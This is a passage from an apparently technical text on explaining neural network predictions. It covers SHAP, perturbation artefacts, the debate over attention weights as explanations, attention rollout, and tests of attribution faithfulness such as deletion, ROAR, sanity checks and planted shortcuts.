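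SHAP, which stands for Shapley additive explanations, connects LIME with the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a linear fit over all combinations returns exactly the Shapley values if a combination with s of the M parts present has this weight:

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of M. With four parts, combinations of one or three parts have a weight of 1/4 and combinations of two have 1/8. The weight is infinite when all parts or none are present, so the fit has to match the model exactly in those two cases. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty inputs the same weight as nearly complete ones. Kernel SHAP runs the fit on a sample of combinations, and Lundberg and Lee found that it reached a given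 accuracy with fewer model calls than sampling orders did.

| Method | Model calls | Score for each camera when either view suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, word erasure | One per part or position, plus one for the original | 0 |
| LIME | Chosen by the user, for example 5,000 | Between 0 and 0.5, depending on the weights |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 in the original experiments | 1, compared with 0.75 for an irrelevant part |
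| Exact Shapley values | 2^M for M parts | 0.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | Chosen by the user | 0.5 |

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with certain desirable properties, including that they add up to the output. The proof assumes that a way of removing parts has already been chosen. They define removing the wrist view as averaging the policy's output over all the wrist views that could accompany the current front view. This average is hard to compute, so people usually assume that the parts are independent and draw replacements from anywhere in the training data. The policy may then receive a front view of a cup on a table with a wrist view of the inside of a drawer, a combination that never occurred in its training data.

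### When the hole changes the prediction

Every method in the table runs the model on inputs that differ from its training data, and a model's output on such inputs can be erratic. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. With random patches missing, the model labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", which fits the grid of black squares but not the worm. Over many photographs, the predicted labels were concentrated in a few categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions were unrelated to the original label.

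The score may therefore drop after someone covers the cup either because the model used the cup or because the covering itself disturbed the model. Covering an unimportant area in the same way can help distinguish these causes. Jain and colleagues did something close to this when they removed the least salient patches first, and ResNet-50 still changed its label quickly. The robot's owner could cover an empty stretch of table with the same grey square used on the cup. If the gripper's path changes as much as it did with the cup covered, the first result is poor evidence that the policy relied on the cup.

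This disturbance can largely determine which regions an explanation ranks highest. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the top-ranked regions for one colour matched those for another barely more than random regions would. In a form of deletion test, removing LIME's top-ranked regions changed the label about as quickly as removing random ones.

### When the score stays high on nonsense

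The opposite error also occurs, when removing the evidence barely changes the score. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They estimated importance with gradient times input, which picked the same words as erasing each in turn. A model that answered questions about a paragraph of text gave the correct answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

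Feng and colleagues repeated this on three tasks: questions about paragraphs, questions about images, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving the paragraph, image or first sentence intact. The shortest inputs they found that kept the prediction averaged 2.27, 2.30 and 1.50 words respectively, and the models' confidence stayed close to its original level. People did much worse on the shortened inputs. Their accuracy on image questions fell from 76% to 41%, and their score on paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32. In most cases, they showed little preference between these inputs and ones with randomly deleted words.

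The models still had the paragraph or the image and might have predicted the answer from that alone. This probably explains part of the result, since a short paragraph contains few plausible answers. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the shortened text is the only input. They attribute this to overconfidence, since training rewards confident correct answers on normal inputs and never teaches a model to assign low confidence to nonsense.

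High confidence after a deletion is thus weak evidence that the remaining words justify the prediction, but the deletion can still expose a real fault. In one example, the model had to answer where the Broncos had practised, using a paragraph about where two football teams practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question, and the model's confidence did not fall, even though nobody can tell which team the question is about without that word. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not to the explanation method, which had correctly found that the name had little effect on the prediction. The importance maps could change sharply between steps, however. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one unimportant word was removed.

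### What to put in the gap

For images, the simplest replacement for a removed region is a plain colour, but this leaves visible edges. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain background "balloon". A fixed colour also may not remove the information. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of painting exactly the pixels of a cup grey, which leaves a silhouette of the cup. Using the average colour does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely resembled those with black.

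Blurring avoids sharp edges, and it reduced but did not eliminate the bias in ResNet-50. However, it removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what completely blurred pictures showed, so a score that stays high after blurring may reflect what is left of the object. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur when they added regions to an empty picture, but constant colours when they deleted regions, because good classifiers can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

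Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible, such as more table where the cup stood. It can avoid leaving a visible hole, which makes it attractive for robot scenes. But the generator may paint another cup, particularly if a saucer is still in view, or add a bowl that the policy then reaches for. The attribution would then depend partly on the generator. Jain and colleagues list generated fills among the options in use but did not test them.

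A natural way to perturb text is to delete a word, but this can leave fragments that reviewers rarely write, such as "the soup was". Other methods replace the word's token with a special mask token, set its embedding to zero, or block the network's attention to it. Substitution uses a language model to suggest words for the gap and averages the classifier's predictions over them.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared all five options. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far the accuracy of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fell on two classification tasks. They removed the same tokens under every option, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. With zero embeddings,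 it was up to 10.45 percentage points lower than with mask tokens, which counts against the zero-embedding reference that Sundararajan and colleagues used for text in Integrated Gradients.

Substitution was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the altered inputs are to the model, but this is questionable for substitution. Replacing "cold" with "delicious" can produce a natural review with the opposite meaning, and a classifier is then right to change its label.

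### What the remedies cost

Hase and colleagues also dispute the usual complaint about unnatural inputs, that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They reply that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. Their own objection is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, and one based on unnatural inputs may not. Suppose a classifier learned the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces a word with a mask token that never appeared in the training data. The score for that token depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started.

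One remedy is to choose replacements that the model can handle. For images, transformers make this possible with little compute, because they can run on a shorter sequence of patches. When Jain and colleagues left patches out of a vision transformer's input, its labels mostly stayed the same or changed to something related. With patches left out, removing LIME's top regions changed the label faster than removing random regions. Even when patches were blacked out instead, the transformer's predictions changed less than ResNet-50's. These were ImageNet classifiers, though, and a policy trained to control a robot arm from complete images may not handle missing patches as well. Sampling realistic replacements applies more widely, but it needs a second model or a store of suitable images, and several model calls for each removal.

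Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, and explanations that had looked no better than random became distinguishable from random ones. Training took around 20 hours on four graphics processors. This produces a different network, so its explanations may not hold for the original. Hase and colleagues avoid this mismatch by applying such training to the model people will use, adding a copy of each example with most of its tokens removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average. It requires control over training, which someone studying a finished commercial model does not have.

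Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be unsure about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The shortest paragraph questions grew from an average of 2.27 words to 4.97, and the question about Tesla was now cut to "spend Astor money on ?". People still scored only 52 on such questions, against 81 on the full ones, so the training only partly solved the problem.

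The third remedy leaves the model unchanged and repeats the analysis with several replacements. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deleting tokens, blocking attention to them, and substituting a mask token or, for image regions, zeros. Using three replacements triples the number of model calls. Averaging also hides any disagreement between the replacements, and that disagreement may be the most useful finding. If the map made with a grey fill highlights the cup and the one made with a blur highlights the edge of the table, the owner should see both.

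How much these repeated model calls matter depends on the size of the model. Jain and colleagues report that a consumer graphics processor ran ResNet-50 on 128 pictures in about 0.04 seconds. At that rate, 8,000 masked pictures take roughly 2.5 seconds. A policy that handles one input at a time and needs a tenth of a second per call would take more than 13 minutes to explain a single movement with a single choice of replacement. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed explanation methods for models with several kinds of input. They found few attempts to adapt perturbation methods to such models, and named heavy computation as a frequent problem.

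## Attention weights as explanations

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so reading them requires no extra model calls, no reference input and no choice of what to substitute for removed parts of the input. They also look like an attribution, because every word or image patch has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. Many researchers have drawn them as heat maps and presented the maps as explanations.

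### From weight to influence

Each layer of a transformer holds one vector, or list of numbers, for every token. An attention step updates the vector at position i with information from all positions. The model derives a query vector from position i and a key and a value vector from every position j. It scores how well the query matches each key, then turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ in the same way that a classifier turns class scores into probabilities. The output is a weighted sum:

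yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector of position j after one more linear transformation. Each layer runs several of these steps, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. The standard version of the language model BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single sentence produces 144 sets of weights.

Suppose a robot policy reads its next movement from one position, and a head at that position gives a weight of 0.6 to the patch showing the red cup. It is tempting to conclude that the robot moved because of the cup. The reasoning has three steps:

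1. The weights set the proportions in which a head mixes the value vectors.
2. A token with a high weight therefore has a large influence on the head's output.
3. The weights therefore show which tokens led to the model's output.

The first step is true by definition. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the second step ignores the length of the vectors. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the sum, whereas a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

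BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia and found that the higher a separator's weight, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancel out. One interpretation is that an attention head puts its weight on the separator when the other tokens hold no useful information, since the weights have to add up to 1 whatever the input.

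The third step assumes that position j still represents token j. This is roughly true in the first layer, but each attention step mixes information from other tokens into every position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and compared the resulting drop in probability with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in the next three, and 0.29 in the last.

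Information can also bypass attention. A residual connection, or skip connection, adds a layer's input to its output, so the vector for "cup" reaches the next layer even if no attention head gives it any weight. Attention weights do not measure how much information takes this route.

### The dispute over text classifiers

The best-known experiments on this question, reported in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), used text classifiers built on an older type of network. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer predicts the label from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

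On seven text classification datasets, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations with leave-one-out scores were similar. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention step. If the vector at "was" already contains information from "waste", a high weight on "was" does not mean the word itself mattered.

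Jain and Wallace next kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. They found such alternatives for many inputs in every dataset. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. A few words strongly indicate the disease, and moving the weights away from them did change positive predictions.

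Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched separately for new weights for each text, so no trained model had produced the weights they found. Reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, and 179 vectors can be combined in many ways that give the same yes-or-no prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one.

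Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed controls for a fairer test. One is to check whether the task needs attention at all. A classifier of news articles scored 0.964 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, when it learned its attention weights, and 0.960 when every weight was fixed at the same value. Shuffling the weights proves little if the model doesn't need attention, so they dropped both news datasets. Another control is to train the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between runs. The weights varied a good deal for negative cases in the diabetes task, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less striking.

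Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original predictions while using different attention. These adversarial models succeeded on all four remaining datasets, although changing the weights usually cost more in accuracy of imitation than the separate searches for each text had implied. In the last test, a simple network that sees each word in isolation received the weights from another model and had to classify the text with them. Its F1 scores were as follows:

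| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and the adversarial ones were much worse on three of the four. Learned attention therefore picks out words that are informative for the task. But a word can be informative without being what the original model relied on, so this result is limited evidence of faithfulness. The adversarial models also count against attention as an attribution, because they made nearly the same predictions as the originals with very different weights. The axiom of implementation invariance requires equal attributions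 for networks that compute the same function.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should caution anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that many irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations with attention weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites work suggesting that the answer depends heavily on the language task. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports an extensive study of whether attention-based explanations improve people's understanding of a model, and concludes that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

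### Correcting for length and depth

Kobayashi and colleagues correct for vector length by replacing the weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. In the example above, this gives 0.09 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. By this measure, separators and punctuation contribute little in BERT. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected values matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights did. But the correction covers only one attention step. A long vector can still have no effect if another vector cancels it or later layers don't use it.

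Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema, follows information through all the layers. It has three steps:

1. Average the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix W.
2. Account for the residual connection by computing A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, so that half of each position's information comes from the position itself.
3. Multiply the matrices A of all the layers.

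Suppose a two-layer model receives the input "red cup". After step 2, the position of "cup" in the first layer takes 0.3 of its information from "red", and the position of "red" keeps 0.6 of its own. In the second layer, the position of "cup" takes 0.8 from itself and 0.2 from the position of "red". The share of the final information at "cup" that comes from "red" is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.2 if only the second layer is counted.

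A slower variant, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the output. In the verb experiment, the final-layer correlation with the word-replacement scores rose from 0.29 for raw attention to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on 100 film-review sentences. There the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients are themselves noisy, so this low agreement does not show which measure is wrong.

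Rollout assumes that the residual connection always carries half the information and that all heads matter equally. It is also biased toward the first tokens in models that generate text, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later position can attend to the first tokens, so they accumulate weight regardless of their content. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before applying either method to such models, which include most VLMs.

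### Adding the target score

Neither raw attention nor rollout uses a target score, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, both give the same map whether the user asks about "cat" or "dog". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that rollout can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, and often highlights irrelevant tokens.

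Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient addresses both problems. Kibria and colleagues describe a later version of Chefer's method that does this for every layer:

Ā = average over heads of max(∇A × A, 0)

A contains a head's attention weights, ∇A contains the gradient of the target score with respect to each weight, and the multiplication is entry by entry. If one head has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.5, the product is 0.3. If another has a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of −0.5, the product is −0.4, which the formula sets to 0. The average over the two heads is 0.15, and the head with the higher weight adds nothing to it. The gradient also depends on the value vectors, because changing the weight on a vector of nearly zero length hardly changes the score.

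A relevance matrix R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it to R + ĀR. For models with separate streams for text and images, the method keeps additional matrices for the relevance of words to patches and of patches to words. These start at zero and grow wherever one stream attends to the other.

The method still hides tokens that lowered the score, because it discards negative products. Like gradient times input, it can also miss a contribution when the score has saturated, because it uses gradients at a single input.

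The 2020 version by Chefer and colleagues multiplies the gradient by a relevance score from LRP instead of the raw attention weight, and so includes the layers between the attention steps. The ordinary LRP rules cause problems at two operations. They double the total relevance when an attention weight multiplies a value. For example, if a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2, and this output has a relevance of 2, each factor gets a relevance of 2. At residual connections, the rules preserve the total but can produce very large numbers. If 100 and −99 add up to 1, and this sum has a relevance of 1, the two inputs get relevances of 100 and −99.

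Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares so that their total stays the same and neither side receives more than the total. In the first example each factor gets 1, and in the second each side gets about 0.5. This keeps the shares from exploding, but the −99, which pulled the output down, now has a positive share. AttnLRP (attention-aware layer-wise relevance propagation) also extends LRP, with its own rules for attention.

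Chefer and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on tests that remove parts of the input or compare heat maps with the outlines of objects. Only the removal tests bear directly on faithfulness.

### Why multimodal research favours attention

Kibria and colleagues reviewed publications from January 2020 to January 2024 on multimodal models, which have several kinds of input or output. Attention-based methods were by far the most common type of explanation, accounting for 34.6% of the papers on explanation algorithms. The review included only models that use attention, so the share among all multimodal models may be lower.

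Much of this popularity comes from convenience. Attention puts words and image patches on a single scale, and where one stream attends to another, it yields a table of weights between words and patches that is easy to draw. But the table hides choices about layers and heads. Many studies in the review used only the last layer or averaged the heads, and some did not state how they had combined them. Researchers have also tested attention weights on navigation agents and compared them with masking on a robot policy.

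Kibria and colleagues note that the validity of attention as an explanation is still contested. They add that attention-based methods capture relations between pairs of tokens but not among larger groups. For example, no single attention weight can represent an interaction between the word "red" and two cups on the table. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more basic challenge from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. The gradient-weighted methods partly address this challenge by using attention as one part of an attribution for a chosen score, so their maps need the same tests as any other saliency map.

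## How explanations are tested, and how classifier methods fared

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, using no classifier and no training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency maps for an ImageNet classifier were strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may well accept it as the reason for the label "bird". The edge picture is plausible as an explanation, but it can't be faithful, because it would look the same whatever the classifier had learned.

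A faithful map can also look wrong. Suppose a classifier that estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner. A faithful map would mark the tag, and a radiologist might wrongly conclude that the explanation method had failed.

Researchers therefore can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, and ordinary trained networks have no known correct map to compare it with. Instead, they remove the parts of the input that the map ranks highest, scramble the network to see whether the map changes, or train a network with a fault they chose.

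### Deletion, insertion and their equivalents for text

A deletion test removes the parts of an input in order of attribution, highest first, and records the target score after each removal. If the input has n parts, and x₋ₖ is the input without its k highest-ranked parts, the average score is:

D = (1/n) Σₖ f(x₋ₖ)

A lower D indicates a better map. Suppose a photograph has four patches and a "cup" score of 0.9. Removing the patches in the order given by one map produces scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so D, their average, is 0.175. Removing them in the order given by another map produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so D is 0.475, and the first map did better. An insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher average is better.

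*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models, has two similar measures. If r is the set of words that an explanation picks out, they are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

In the soup review, the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the whole sentence and 0.3 without "cold". If it gives 0.85 for "cold" alone, that word has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3) and a sufficiency of 0.05 (0.9 − 0.85). A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Both measures are needed because an explanation can do well on only one of them. If the review had said "cold and bland", "cold" alone might still have been enough for the label, but removing it would have left "bland" to support the label.

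The benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. It scores agreement with those passages separately from faithfulness, and its paper describes measuring faithfulness as a topic ripe for more research.

All these measures run the model on incomplete inputs, so they share the main problem of perturbation methods. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the problem is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, which cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures. This means a map can do well in a deletion test by ranking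 highly the pixels whose removal most disturbs the network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues made retraining part of the test, which they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
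4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 input numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 useless numbers first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the useful numbers.

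They then tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each ranking and each level of removal. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level on all three datasets, and no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad also did no better than the random ranking, although it averages 15 maps.

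Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels scattered over the picture.

The failed methods may still have identified pixels that the first network relied on. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a new network can often reconstruct what a scattered set of missing pixels showed. Similarly, if the policy for the robot with two cameras is retrained without the front view, it can learn to use the wrist view instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one explained, and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone.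 Steady accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the original network ignored the removed pixels, though a drop in accuracy is good evidence that they were informative.

Later results partly support this reply. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, was among the best methods, while removing up to 70% of pixels, starting with those Integrated Gradients ranked highest, left accuracy unchanged. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed somewhat. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps.

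The defence of Integrated Gradients has limits, though. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found it weak under ROAR, and suggested that satisfying axioms does not replace testing. That comparison covered eight methods at five levels with three runs each. These 120 training runs would have required too much computation on ImageNet.

### Scrambling the network

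Another test takes less computation and checks only whether a map depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network performed no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no connection with the pictures. If a method gives much the same map for the original network and either altered network, the map can't explain what the original learned.

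Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. For a model trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit.

The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how one compared the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the shape of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Because both methods multiply by the input, even random gradients produce a picture of the digit when the input is a handwritten digit on a black background. A user who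 ignores the signs may therefore be looking mostly at the input.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images used. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it for good reason. The paper's test pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation marked the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for random networks, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients. This weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation altogether, but someone using it on ordinary photographs still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

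Passing this test proves little, however, because even arbitrary numbers computed from the weights would change when the weights change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that some methods that failed it had done well on other measures, so a single good score is a poor reason to choose a method.

### Planting a shortcut

If researchers decide in advance what a network will rely on, they know what a correct explanation map should highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one chosen category. To check whether a network relied on the addition, they inserted it into images that the network had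 assigned to other categories. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the chosen category, and as clean if it assigned fewer than 10% to it.

They compared each attribution with a map that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The results for hand X-rays containing the tag were:

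| Method | Faulty classifier | Clean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods found the tag in the first column, which is encouraging. The second column contains false alarms, since the clean classifier did not use the tag. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 with the faulty classifier and 0.76 with the clean one, so it pointed to the tag more strongly when the classifier did not use it. One possible cause is the tag's sharp edges, which some methods mark in any network. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

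A developer who does not suspect a shortcut may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions do not expose the fault in this case, but their figures support this less clearly than the paper suggests. For hand X-rays without a tag, the gradient maps of the faulty and clean classifiers had a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak on their scale, so the fault did change the maps. But a developer normally has no clean copy for comparison and would not notice. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite experiments by Bastings and colleagues in which a method's success depended on the task, the dataset and the kind of shortcut.

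### What people do with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were told beforehand that there might be a shortcut. Among the rest, people who saw no explanation gave both clean and faulty classifiers a median of 4, while people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the clean one a median of 4 and the faulty one a median of 3. The maps made people less willing to recommend the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it.

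A warning did not help the SmoothGrad group, whose median for the faulty classifier stayed at 3. Only participants given both a warning and a TCAV explanation rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a category's score, so someone must first name the suspected shortcut.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge single predictions. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the explanations included Grad-CAM maps and prototypes, which are patches of training images that a model compares with the new picture. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a second task, they saw four predictions for one picture, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The category names were hidden so that participants could not answer just by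 recognising the object. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study's design for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which produces unreliable answers, and for hiding the similarity values that prototype models use to reach a decision. These objections mostly concern prototypes and do little to defend heat maps. A better defence is that a heat map can be faithful without helping people spot errors. If a classifier misidentifies a bird because of its wing, a faithful map marks the wing, and nothing about the map looks wrong.

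### When methods disagree

A user who runs several methods often gets several answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features came out on top. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined feature agreement as the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common:

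agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method ranks "cold" first and "soup" second, and another reverses them, feature agreement for k = 2 is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a classifier of news texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top superpixels, but the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. For a model that predicts reoffending from seven features, they compared the top five. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and the fairly high values they report are weaker evidence of agreement than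 they seem.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the reoffending data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so both can be correct. Users seldom choose a method with this difference in mind. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them, in 86% of the responses people described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know.

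*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This gives users more consistent explanations of a new model, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful, and the approach does not help with models already in use.

### What complete attributions cannot tell

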